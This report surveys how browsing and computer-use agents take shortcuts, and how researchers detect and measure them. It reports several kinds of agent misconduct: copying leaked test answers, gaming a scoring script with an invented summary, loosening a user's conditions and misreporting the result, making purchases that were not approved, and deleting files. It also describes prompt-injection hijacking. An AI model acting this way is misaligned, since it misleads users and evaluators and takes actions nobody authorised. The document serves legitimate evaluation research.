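# Shortcut exploitation by browsing and computer-use agents

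## What are web and computer-use agents, and what counts as a shortcut?

A web or computer-use agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with tools that let it act. It can query a search engine, open a page, click a button or run a program, then use the result to choose its next action. A search agent answers questions by repeatedly searching the web and reading pages. OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research are commercial examples. A computer-use agent operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes through a terminal (a window for typed commands).

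Web and computer-use agents sometimes reach their goal in a way nobody intended. A search agent taking a test may come across the test's answers on a public page. A computer-use agent told to book a flight may book one that doesn't meet one of the conditions and report the job as done. AI researchers have long studied such behaviour in other systems and call it specification gaming.

### The agent loop

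A program called the harness sits between the model and the computer. It gives the model its tools, carries out the actions the model requests and records the run. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes a cycle in which the harness sends the task to the model, the model returns a list of actions, and the harness carries them out in order and sends back a screenshot of the updated screen. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions. Most actions are things a person does with a mouse and keyboard, such as clicking, scrolling, typing and dragging.

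Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes the same cycle and calls it the agent loop. Google's *Computer use* describes it too, and adds that recent Gemini models return a stated reason for each action. Anthropic's loop ends when the model replies without requesting an action, which the harness treats as completion, or when the run reaches a turn limit. The loop itself does not verify that the task is done, and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds without checking that its actions succeeded.

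The agent also has a limited record of what it has seen. In *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for desktop agents, the model receives one screenshot per step and keeps the text of all its earlier actions, but only the 20 most recent screenshots. It can therefore use a fare rule it last saw thirty steps ago only if it wrote the rule down.

A search agent runs the same loop mostly on text. In the notation of *AgentIR* (2026), a run of T turns is the sequence

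H_T = (τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τ_T, a_T)

where τ is the model's written reasoning at a turn, a is its action and o is the observation that comes back. An action is either a search call or the final answer. The final answer closes the sequence, so no observation follows it. The full record of a run is its trajectory. Search agents commonly have a further action for opening and reading a page, and *OpenSaC* (2026) adds a way for the model to group searching, filtering and merging into a short program, so that fewer intermediate results pass back through the model.

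Observations differ from one harness to another. *ComponentBench* (2026) runs the same tasks under four arrangements:

- a screenshot plus the accessibility tree, a text description of buttons and fields that software provides for aids such as screen readers;
- a screenshot with numbers drawn over everything the agent can click;
- a bare screenshot, on which the agent has to point by pixel coordinates;
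- a browser framework that also passes on the page's underlying structure.

*OS-Omni* (2026) uses bare screenshots as its main setting because every platform can supply them, while accessibility trees are sometimes incomplete or missing. For web tasks, though, the browser tool in Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* reads the page's structure alongside the screenshot.

A search agent produces an answer and usually leaves the pages it read unchanged, while a computer-use agent changes something, such as by editing a file, sending a message, or paying for a booking. Claude can return several actions in one batch, and a single batch can complete a multistep action. Anthropic therefore advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to place that check before each individual action.

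### How a grader judges the result

The grader is whatever decides whether the agent completed the task: a program, another model or a person.

Testers usually evaluate search agents by answer matching. They write questions that each have one short correct answer and compare the agent's answer with it. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of browsing questions about Korean subjects, requires that each answer be unique, stable over time, hard to find by direct search and easy to verify once found. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) likewise required its question writers to confirm that each question has exactly one short answer. This kind of grading is easy and repeatable, but it gives an agent that worked through twenty searches the same score as one that remembered the answer from training or copied it from a leaked file.

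Computer-use agents more often face a state check. *cua-speedrun* (2026) defines a task as x = (E, s⁰, p, V), where E is an environment, s⁰ is its starting state, p is an instruction in ordinary language and V is a verification function that tests whether the agent did what the instruction asked. In *LabOSBench* (2026), where agents operate simulated scientific instruments in a browser, the harness queries the state of the page after every step. A state check covers only the conditions its author included. If V checks for a confirmed booking under $400, a non-refundable ticket passes even if the user wanted a refundable one.

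Fixed rules work poorly when an agent can go wrong in many ways, so some researchers have a second language model judge the trajectory. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, used such a judge to spot agents that pursue a goal regardless of feasibility, safety or context. On 48 trajectories, its verdicts matched the majority view of three human annotators 93.75% of the time. The judge caught every case the humans had flagged, though about one in eleven of its own flags was wrong. All 48 trajectories came from a single agent model, so the agreement rate may not hold for others.

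Outside a test the grader is usually the user, who sees a confirmation e-mail or a few paragraphs with links, and seldom the trajectory.

### Specification gaming and shortcuts

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its everyday example is a student who copies another student's homework. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) give a definition that makes cases easier to count. An action qualifies if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. Many authors call this reward hacking. Others keep that term for exploits that a model learns during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error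 against a numerical score.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour. They distinguish systems that exploit a flawed score, satisfying the letter of a task without solving it, from systems that break out of constraints their developers believed were in place. Hamin and Edelman make a related distinction for tests in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. In solution contamination, a model finds information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automated scoring, for instance by disabling the checks inside a coding test. They call both "evaluation cheating" because both spoil the measurement.

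That vocabulary suits a test better than a user's errand, which may not be measured at all. An agent that buys something its user never approved may not have raised any score. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a broader definition, which covers any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal in a way the task was not meant to permit. A definition that works for both tests and errands has to cover the result and the route, so a shortcut here is a route that meets the stated or measured goal while skipping the intended work, missing the intended result or breaking an implied limit.

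An agent's behavior can count as a shortcut whether or not the agent intended it. NIST states that whether a solution undermines a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent. It treats whether the model understood, or should have understood, that it was violating an expectation as a separate question, one that is important for real-world use. AISI also uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent. This approach is practical because a trajectory shows what an agent did and whatever reasoning it wrote down, so requiring proof of motive would leave many cases undecided.

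### One request, nine outcomes

Take an invented request to a computer-use agent, with the cities and the date already given: "book the cheapest refundable flight under $400".

In an honest success, the agent compares the airlines, reads the fare rules, finds that the cheapest refundable seat costs $362 and books it. In an honest failure, the cheapest refundable seat costs $431, so the agent reports this and buys nothing. A grader that checks only for a booking would give that run a zero, although a sensible user would want the agent to stop there. In a plain error, the agent enters the 12th of the month instead of the 21st and books the wrong day. The run misses the stated goal, and any check that includes the date will catch it.

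An unusual route is not a shortcut by itself. The agent might harmlessly save time by writing a short script that reads the fares off the page and sorts them, instead of clicking. OpenAI supports this way of working for developers and trains its models for it. The same script could break the rules elsewhere. For example, one agent in *cua-speedrun*, OpenAI's Codex, is instructed to use only the supplied interface when it works on the test desktop.

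Suppose the request is a test item on a mock airline site, and the test's makers have published the expected flight number. The agent finds their file and books that flight without comparing any fares. This kind of shortcut is a retrieved answer, because the agent looked up the correct booking instead of doing the intended work.

The agent might instead exploit a missing check on the site. The booking form offers student fares without checking who is a student, so the agent breaks the airline's rules by selecting one for a traveller who is not, which lowers the price of a refundable ticket to $380.

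A third agent finds no refundable ticket under $400, books one that can only be exchanged for airline credit, and reports that it booked a "flexible" flight. This is constraint relaxation, in which an agent drops or loosens one of the user's conditions. Booking something else altogether, such as a flight to another city, would be target substitution. A check for a confirmed booking under $400 would accept either booking. If the agent had asked first and the user had agreed, this would not be constraint relaxation, because the user would have changed the request.

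The unapproved purchase is harder to judge because "book" does authorise a purchase, but only of one ticket. Suppose members of the airline's fare club pay $390 for a refundable seat, and the agent buys a $60 membership to get that price. The ticket meets every stated condition, but the user has also paid for a membership they never asked for. OpenAI's guide lists financial transactions among the actions for which an agent should always ask at the moment of acting. By that standard, the agent should confirm even the ticket purchase, although a plain reading of "book" doesn't require it.

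Last, the airline's site shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, and the agent solves it and makes an otherwise correct booking. The agent has passed an access gate, which is anything a site uses to limit who may enter, such as a login, a paywall or a bot block. OpenAI tells developers to have the agent ask the user before solving a CAPTCHA, and to have the user take over when the next step would be getting past a paywall. The user didn't mention CAPTCHAs or paywalls when requesting the booking.

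If the definition of a shortcut leaves out intent, it is hard to separate a plain error from a relaxed condition. Suppose an agent is told to book a refundable ticket but misreads the fare rules and books a non-refundable one. If the check covers only the price, the run passes, and the outcome is the same as if the agent had noticed the problem and booked the ticket anyway. The trajectory can distinguish the two cases if the agent wrote down that the fare was non-refundable. If it wrote nothing, the people counting shortcuts have to decide how to classify the doubtful cases, and the rate they publish will depend partly on that decision.

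### How prompt injection differs

A web agent can also go wrong because someone attacks it. CAISI defines agent hijacking as a form of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker inserts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, causing unintended, harmful actions. In the flight example, an advertisement on the booking page might contain text telling the agent to send the traveller's passport details to a stranger. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Developers respond by restricting whose instructions can authorize an action; OpenAI, for example, counts only direct instructions from the user as permission. Hijacking differs from the shortcuts above because in those cases the agent is still working on the user's request and no third party has redirected it.

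Shayegani and colleagues show that agents can go badly wrong with no attacker present. Thirty of their 90 tasks left something ambiguous or unstated. One told the agent to run a script that tidies the current directory. The directory held two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name, ran it without reading it and deleted every file. Another agent assumed a citizenship and a disability to lower a tax bill. Across nine models, the newest from 2025, the judge found that agents intended to proceed despite the ambiguity in 74% of these tasks on average, and fully carried out that intention in 42.6%. Shayegani and colleagues had refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, so the results show that it can occur without an attacker but give little indication of how common it is in ordinary use.

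### Three questions to ask of any case

What did the user or tester ask for? What did the grader check? Which limits did the request imply without stating them?

In one of the test settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a model had to complete a set of tasks, each described in its own file, and save its answers. One file, which should have led to a summary of an article, was empty. The tester had asked for a real summary, but the prompt stated that the grader checked only that every task had an answer in the right basic format. The unstated limit was that the summary had to be based on an article. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 saw that the article was missing, read the scoring script and invented a summary in the format the script accepted.

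Few people would defend that summary, but the third question is harder to answer on the open web, where more parties have a say. OpenAI's list settles it for purchases, CAPTCHAs and paywalls by giving developers written limits. But a user who types a one-line request about a flight has probably never seen that list, and the airline has its own terms.

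## How do researchers detect a shortcut?

On the mock airline site, checking the booking cannot show whether an agent compared the fares or copied the published flight number. To find out, researchers need evidence from the run itself, or a test designed so that the two methods produce different results.

### Access, intention, use and effect

The claim that an agent cheated by finding the answer combines four facts, and each needs its own evidence:

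- access: a search result, page or file put the answer in front of the agent;
- intention: the agent went looking for the answer, or recognised it and chose to rely on it;
- use: the answer shaped what the agent submitted;
- effect: the score came out higher than it would have without the answer.

Looking for a leaked answer, gaining access to it, and scoring higher because of it don't always occur together. A search engine can return a leaked answer to an innocent query, so the agent gains access without looking for it. An agent can also search for an answer file and fail to find it, or copy an answer it would have worked out anyway, in which case copying doesn't change its score.

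Researchers cannot determine any of the four from a score alone. An agent can reach a correct answer through honest work, a lucky guess or a copied file, and it may have tried to copy even if its answer is wrong. Effect is the difference between the agent's scores with and without the answer available, so measuring it requires both scores.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HackDetect, an audit method built on a similar chain of questions: whether the test exposed a shortcut, whether the agent exploited it, and whether the resulting score misleads. HackDetect does not count a run as misleading if the agent reads a hidden file but submits nothing derived from it. A score can also mislead when the agent has exploited nothing, as when the grader in the WildClawBench benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission. HackDetect records how far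 the agent engaged with the shortcut, from ignoring it to building something around it, but does not classify the agent's intention.

### Reading trajectories

The most direct method is to read the agent's trajectory. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an article from the data company Scale AI, describes a computer-use agent that had to write two financial risk reports. The agent opened the file of expected answers and copied them word for word. Its reports looked perfect and passed. The trajectory shows that the agent opened the file, and the matching text shows that it used the answers. Reading the trajectory cannot show whether the agent could have passed without the file.

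People can read dozens of trajectories this way, but not tens of thousands. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in web navigation, coding, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced logs of 2.5 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). To search the logs, they used Docent, a tool in which a language model looks through trajectories for behaviour that the researcher describes in ordinary language. With GPT-5 as the judge, they checked 2,184 trajectories from four of the benchmarks for violations of instructions, failed tool calls and several other behaviours, including cheating.

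One of the four was AssistantBench, a set of research tasks on the open web. The judge had instructions to flag any run whose apparent success depended on leaked material, forbidden tools, tricks specific to the benchmark or manipulation of the grader. Kapoor and colleagues report eight cases in which an agent found the correct answer on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, or on the preprint site arXiv. Agents could find answers online because the researchers had used AssistantBench's publicly available tasks.

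The paper's abstract describes agents "searching for the benchmark on HuggingFace instead of solving a task". The three cases in the paper are milder. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typed an ordinary query about dog genome files, clicked a result and landed on a Hugging Face page with its own task on it. It wrote that the page appeared to contain the question but not the answer, and searched elsewhere. In another, GPT-4.1 had to find a paintball venue in Cologne within walking distance of a karting track. It came across the answer in a summary of an arXiv page but did not use it and submitted a blank answer.

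The remaining case is harder to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was looking for a place to eat that was open at 11pm on Wednesdays and as close as possible to a park in Connecticut. It found the exact question in a Hugging Face dataset, with "McDonald's" as the answer, and noted that the dataset seemed to be a benchmark for AI systems. It then planned a search to confirm that a McDonald's near the park was open at that hour and was the closest option. This shows only that the agent had access to the leaked answer and may have begun to use it. None of the three printed excerpts shows an agent submitting a leaked answer, and the only printed query that led to Hugging Face was not a search for the benchmark.

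The count of eight also depends on how well the judge works. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of its flags by hand and found that 87% of 49 flags for instruction violations on AssistantBench were correct. This check did not include the cheating flags. They measured only precision, the share of flags that are correct, because missed cases are much harder to find in long trajectories, so the true number could be higher than eight.

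Shao and colleagues measured how often their judge missed shortcuts. They hand-labelled 53 trajectories from Frontier Science, a benchmark of research questions whose solutions often appear in published papers. The judge caught 29 of the 38 runs they had labelled as copying from the source paper. It also flagged two of the 12 runs in which the agent had worked out the answer itself. The judge that Shayegani and colleagues used missed nothing in a small test, but it was detecting recklessness, which may be easier to spot than copying.

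Model judges also have less obvious weaknesses. When Shi and colleagues gave their judge three identical copies of the same work, it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. In another test, the software that fed documents to the judge had dropped the charts from a financial memo. The judge wrote that it could not verify the chart data but still marked those items correct. Both tests used finished work rather than trajectories, but a judge reading a computer-use trajectory without its screenshots could make the same kind of mistake.

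### Wrong cards at a simulated airline

Kapoor and colleagues also found agents misusing payment cards while booking flights in TAU-bench Airline, where the agent works as a customer service representative for a mock airline. A language model plays the customer and the bookings exist only in a test database, so no real card was involved.

Researchers can learn more about an agent's failures from its logs than from its score, because many benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to act and to one that spends twice the customer's budget. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method when the customer's budget was $1,000. In another, it paid with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the purchase. GPT-5 also completed a purchase with the wrong payment method.

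The log inspection also revealed a fault in the test. The agents in these runs had received a file of worked examples from the benchmark's official repository, and the file contained items from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on the runs when they discovered this, and they discarded the scores. The leak makes the accuracy figures meaningless. The wrong charges still happened, but a handful of examples from a faulty setup is weak evidence of how often they happen.

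It is also doubtful that these were shortcuts, and most look like plain errors. Kapoor and colleagues list them as unsafe actions, and nothing in their descriptions suggests that using the wrong card made the job easier.

### What visible reasoning shows about intention

Trajectories usually include text in which the model explains its next step. This text is the closest researchers have to direct evidence of intention, but it can be ambiguous. In the McDonald's case, the agent wrote that it had found "a definitive answer" in the dataset and then planned a search to verify it. An agent could write this because it doubted the source, or because it had already settled on the leaked answer and wanted support for it.

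A model's stated reasoning can leave out a consideration that affected its action, or give a reason that made no difference. Some trajectories contain hardly any reasoning. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for browser agents, asked every model to write down its observations and reasoning at each step. The GPT models tested, and two smaller models from Google and Alibaba, did not adequately support this, so their logs lack these notes. If such a log contains no stated plan to cheat, that is not evidence for or against cheating.

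A model's written reasoning is stronger evidence of a shortcut when its actions match. If a model writes that it will look for the benchmark's dataset and its next query contains the dataset's name, the search is hard to explain as innocent. Shi and colleagues warn against concluding that an agent cheated because the test was weak. They audit separately whether a scoring rubric can be gamed and whether a particular agent gamed it, and they accept only the agent's trajectory as evidence that it did.

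### Searching logs for addresses and queries

A cheaper method is to have a program scan every tool call for signs of a shortcut, such as the benchmark's name in a query, the address of a site that hosts datasets, the exact wording of a test question, or the address of a published walkthrough like those Hamin and Edelman describe in their review of cheating. The scan covers every run and gives the same result if repeated.

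Searching the AssistantBench logs for Hugging Face addresses would have flagged both of the Claude cases above, without distinguishing the agent that moved on from the one that dwelt on the answer. It would also have flagged an agent that visited Hugging Face for a good reason, such as reading a model's documentation. Shao and colleagues therefore treat a match only as a reason to look closer. Their filter is deliberately broad, and a judge then checks whether the file or page influenced the submission and whether the grader gave credit for it. On 21 hand-labelled runs from a machine-learning benchmark, HackDetect agreed with the labels every time. In some of those runs, an agent read a held-out file without using it.

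Searching for the addresses of sites known to leak answers misses any site that isn't on the list. Searching for the text of the answer helps when the answer is long and distinctive, but a short one like "McDonald's" appears on many pages that don't leak the answer. Some shortcuts don't involve a leaked page at all, so there is no address to find. On one AssistantBench task, o4-mini could not access a review site and returned a value from what it called external knowledge, without having retrieved anything. Kapoor and colleagues note that some agents achieved higher accuracy on that benchmark by guessing from common patterns than by doing the required search.

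### Closing the route and rerunning the task

Trajectories and log searches can show that an agent accessed a shortcut and sometimes that it used it, but measuring the shortcut's effect requires a comparison. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their analysis of failures. To learn whether an error had caused a failure, they would have had to save the run's state, correct the error and replay the rest, which they could not afford.

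For a suspected shortcut, the tester removes the route and runs the same agent on the same tasks again. Shao and colleagues write the result as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it.

Suppose an agent answers 62 of 100 questions correctly, and the log shows that it opened a page of leaked answers on 12 of them and got all 12 right. The tester blocks the page and reruns the test. The agent now answers 55 correctly, including five of the 12, and the other 88 results stay the same. The leak therefore added seven correct answers, so G is 0.07. Subtracting all 12 from the original score would overcorrect, because the agent answered five of them correctly without the leak.

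The comparison is cleanest when the tester can remove the shortcut without changing anything else. In one probe by Shao and colleagues, an agent must work out from data which variables cause which. The program that generated the data listed causes before their effects, and an agent that relied on this order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639. Shuffling the variables removes the clue without making the intended task any harder.

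On the open web, blocking a suspected shortcut tends to block legitimate material too. A blocklist that covers Hugging Face also removes documentation, which may itself lower the score. The agent may also find a copy of the answers on another site, which makes the gap between the blocked and unblocked scores too small. Both the pages and the model can change between the two runs. Together AI, a company that hosts models for others, began serving a new version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day the new version came out. Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their evaluations only once because of high costs, and a gap of a few points between single runs may be noise.

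The meaning of a published score gap therefore depends on which runs were compared. For Frontier Science, Shao and colleagues report that removing access to the answer lowers the score by 0.447, and they describe this as a comparison with source-free runs of the same tasks. Yet 0.447 is also exactly the difference between the average score of trajectories that closely match the source paper (0.850) and the average of the rest (0.403). If the figure comes from that difference, the runs were grouped by what the agents did rather than by what access they were given, and an agent that is better at finding papers may also be better at answering the questions. The gap would then overstate the effect of the shortcut.

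Researchers can't tell from even a perfect rerun whether an agent took a shortcut intentionally. When a leaked page is removed, an agent that originally found it by accident loses as many points as one that searched for it by name.

### Planting decoys

A tester who controls the website can build it so that different mistakes produce different answers. Yuan and colleagues did this in WebForge, whose 934 tasks run on self-contained mock websites. In their example, the user wants to book a wedding venue in May 2026 for 80 guests with premium catering. The date must be in one of the two cheaper price bands, while the white roses are in full bloom, and preferably on a Saturday. The price calendar allows 15 to 31 May and the bloom chart allows 13 to 19 May, so the only Saturday that meets both conditions is the 16th.

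Many test sites would show an error after a wrong booking. This one returns a confirmation code in the normal format, and the code depends on the mistake:

| What the agent booked | Confirmation code |
|---|---|
| 16 May, 80 guests, premium catering | GEG-2026-05841 (correct) |
| A valid date that is not a Saturday | GEG-2026-05842 |
| The wrong catering | GEG-2026-05991 |
| The wrong number of guests | GEG-2026-05118 |
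| A date outside 15–19 May | GEG-2026-05294 |

Researchers can build a test booking site that gives a different code depending on which condition the booking missed. In the flight example from the previous section, the site would give one code for a refundable ticket and another for a ticket that can only be exchanged for airline credit. The tester can then identify the missed condition without reading the agent's trajectory. The agent cannot tell from the code that anything went wrong, so it has no cue to go back and try other options until one works.

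A decoy code shows which condition the agent missed, but not why. An agent that booked Friday the 15th may have forgotten the Saturday request, misread the calendar, or decided that Friday was close enough, and only the last is constraint relaxation. The code also does not expose an agent that took the correct answer from the site's files. Yuan and colleagues encode the stored codes to discourage this, but the encoding has no secret key, and their grader checks only the final answer, not the agent's steps.

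Testers can also plant errors to check the grader, not just the agent. Shi and colleagues had coding models write 603 checking programs, all of which gave full marks to the reference answer. They then took 38 tasks and corrupted the most important number in each finished document. None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but averaged it with many correct items, so the score dropped by at most 10.7%. Such a checker would also pass an agent that had skipped the central calculation.

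### Requiring evidence for each step

When testers cannot plant decoys, as on a real airline's website, they can ask the agent to show where each part of its answer came from. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for 420 tasks on 108 live websites. A typical task spans several sites and involves about seven complex operations, such as dragging a map or setting a date range, and four visual reading steps, such as finding a value on a chart.

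A language model turns each task into a tree of pass-or-fail checks, with at least one check for every required operation. The agent's answer must include a result that reflects each operation and a link to a page that supports that result. A judge model opens the linked page and compares it with the result. For example, if a task involves filtering laptops by price on a shop's site, a check might require the price of the chosen laptop and a link to a page that shows it.

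Some checks are critical, and failing one reduces the whole branch's score to zero. If all the critical checks pass, the branch receives the average of its other checks, or full marks if there are none. For example, a branch that passes its two critical checks and three of its four other checks scores 0.75. This avoids the averaging problem that Shi and colleagues found, in which a serious error barely lowers the total.

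Xu and colleagues say that guessed answers, plain search queries and direct links all fail these checks. That is plausible for guesses, which come with no supporting page. The case is weaker for the other two because the verification is indirect. A page that supports the claimed price shows that the price is right, but not that the agent used the filter to find it. An agent could reach the same page from a search engine, or cite a page it never opened, and only its trajectory would show this.

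The checks can also fail runs that took no shortcut. Of the 198 tasks used for the main comparison, the best agent, Manus, met every requirement on 8.0%, and graduate students with an hour per task did so on 10.0%. Xu and colleagues examined the failed human runs and found that people could carry out the individual steps but had typically missed one required constraint in a long task.

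## How often do search agents retrieve leaked test answers, and how much do scores rise?

Researchers usually find that search agents retrieve leaked answers for a few percent of a test's questions, though one agent did so for 60%. Overall scores rise much less than one might expect from these rates. In the studies below, they fell by at most about five points after researchers blocked the leaks.

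Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. It occurs when an agent retrieves material derived from the test it is taking, and that material gives clues to the answer. An older problem is training-data contamination, in which a model's training text includes the test's questions and answers, so the model may remember them.

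Search-time contamination leaves a record in the agent's trajectory, and a tester can rerun the test without the page that leaked the answers. Training contamination is harder to check because it is in the model's weights, which outsiders can rarely inspect, and blocking a website does not remove it. Search-time contamination can also affect a model that finished training before anyone wrote the test. A test with no leaks at release may have many a year later, because people keep copying and discussing its questions.

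### Perplexity's agents and Hugging Face

Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested three search agents from Perplexity in May and June 2025. They chose Perplexity because its interface lets testers block individual sites and filter pages by date. The agents took three tests written for models without web access. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual ones, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

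The makers of HLE and GPQA had restricted access to their datasets on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded open copies. Some had also removed the canary string, a marker that helps AI developers exclude a test from training data. In one run, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer to an HLE question, compared it with the labelled answer in an open copy, and submitted the labelled answer.

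Han and colleagues counted the leaks with a short program that flagged a question if the agent had retrieved any Hugging Face address containing the test's name.

| Test | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

The abstract gives a rate of about 3% for all three tests. That is about right for HLE, but the rate for all nine runs combined is 2.1%.

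Like other address searches, this one can flag harmless pages and miss real leaks. It would count a Hugging Face dataset about athletes, because "athlete" contains "hle". It also misses every copy outside Hugging Face, which Han and colleagues name as their main limitation.

On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on flagged questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on flagged questions. Flagged questions might just be easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and had the agents answer them again. Accuracy on these questions fell by "approximately 15%", according to the abstract.

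The text doesn't specify which test or agent that figure describes, or whether it means percent or percentage points. If an agent had answered 40% of the flagged questions correctly, a fall of 15 percentage points would leave 25%, but a fall of 15 percent would leave 34%. The results appear only in a chart. In the copy on Scale AI's website, titled *Search time Contamination*, the chart's axis is labelled "Accuracy Difference (%)", which suggests percentage points. The abstract of the later workshop version, *Search-Time Data Contamination*, mentions the fall but not its size.

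Han and colleagues also reran the full tests with different filters. Blocking Hugging Face lowered the HLE and SimpleQA scores modestly, while turning off search lowered them far more. Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high on HLE with search as without it. Most of that gain therefore came from other sites, which may hold both legitimate evidence and more leaked answers.

Limiting the agents to pages published before each test's release also lowered the HLE and SimpleQA scores. The excluded pages could have contained leaked answers or other useful information. The date filter also relies on metadata that some pages lack. These results don't give a separate estimate for leaks outside Hugging Face.

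### Three levels of leakage

An agent can retrieve a test's address without ever seeing an answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three levels:

- benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include an address that appears to belong to a test or an exam site;
- question-context leakage: the agent retrieves the question's exact wording or its source passage, without the answer;
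- explicit answer leakage: the agent retrieves the question together with its correct answer.

They detect the first level by matching addresses against a list of patterns. For the second, a program finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the question's. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, checks whether a page also gives the answer. On 160 hand-labelled questions, the judge detected 83.3% of the explicit leaks with no false positives.

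Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose full trajectories are open to inspection. It answered 6,803 questions from six medical tests:

| Test | Questions | With an explicit answer leak | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 24.3% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 42 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 2.7% |
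| HLE-149 (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 3 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 0.9% |

MedMCQA stands out because exam-preparation sites and forums republish its questions, which come from Indian medical entrance exams. The agent correctly answered about 95% of the 507 leaked MedMCQA questions.

To see how each kind of leak affects an agent during a run, Wang and colleagues borrowed a survival model from medical statistics. It treats each turn as a unit of time and the first correct answer as the event:

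h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t))

Here h(t) is the chance that the agent reaches the correct answer at turn t, given that it hasn't yet done so, and h₀(t) is that chance when no leak has occurred. Each x represents one level of leakage and changes from 0 to 1 when a leak of that level occurs. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is the factor by which a leak multiplies the agent's chance of success at each turn.

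For explicit answers, the ratio ranged from 2.2 on Medbullets to 8.9 on HLE-149. For metadata it was below 1 on five of the six tests, meaning agents were slower to reach the correct answer after a suspicious address appeared. One likely reason is that hard questions require longer searches, which turn up more addresses of every kind. The patterns are also broad, matching any GitHub address and any address containing the word "question" or "test", and they flagged about 41% of MedXpertQA.

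Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, a figure from HLE-149. It appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.83%) and its score on the 77 questions with no suspicious address (20.78%). That difference measures inflation only if the two sets of questions are equally hard.

Explicit answer leaks can account for at most 2.0 of the four points. Only three of the 149 questions had such a leak, and the agent answered all three correctly, so the most it could have lost without the leaks is those three questions. The subtraction that gave the four-point figure gives a negative number on MedMCQA, where explicit leaks were most common, so it is a poor measure of how much leaks inflate scores.

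### Five agents on BrowseComp

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for building and testing search agents. It also examines five other teams' agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that each describe an obscure answer through indirect clues. It compares each agent's scores before and after blocking leaked answers.

Pang and colleagues detect leaks in two stages. A program first flags any search or page request aimed at a known benchmark source, such as an address containing "browsecomp" or "huggingface". A judge model then checks whether the returned content closely matches the question. They write that a run counts as a leak only if both stages flag it, but the caption of their results table defines the rate as the share of runs "attempting to access" such material, which would also include failed attempts. They describe no human check of the judge's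 decisions.

Their safeguards block dataset pages, GitHub repositories and any query or address that contains a benchmark's name, and they limit which local files the agent can read. The table gives accuracy in percent with and without these safeguards:

| Agent | Leakage rate | Leaked questions, open | Leaked questions, blocked | All questions, open | All questions, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
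| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 63.4 | 58.3 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 65.9 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 69.6 |

Agents found leaked answers by searching for a question's exact wording, opening dataset records on Hugging Face, reading published records of earlier test runs, reading research papers that print test questions with their answers, and going through benchmark repositories and their bug reports.

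In one case, an agent opened a file on GitHub called trajectory_search.json. The file was a log of another agent's attempt at the same question, and it contained the answer. Such a log can be more useful than an answer key because it may also include the queries and evidence that led to the answer.

Han and colleagues released all of their logs so that others could check their work, but warned that published logs can spread a test's contents beyond the original source. Wang and colleagues also call for search trajectories to be made public. The GitHub case suggests that testers who publish them should keep the answers out of public view, or at least out of reach of search engines.

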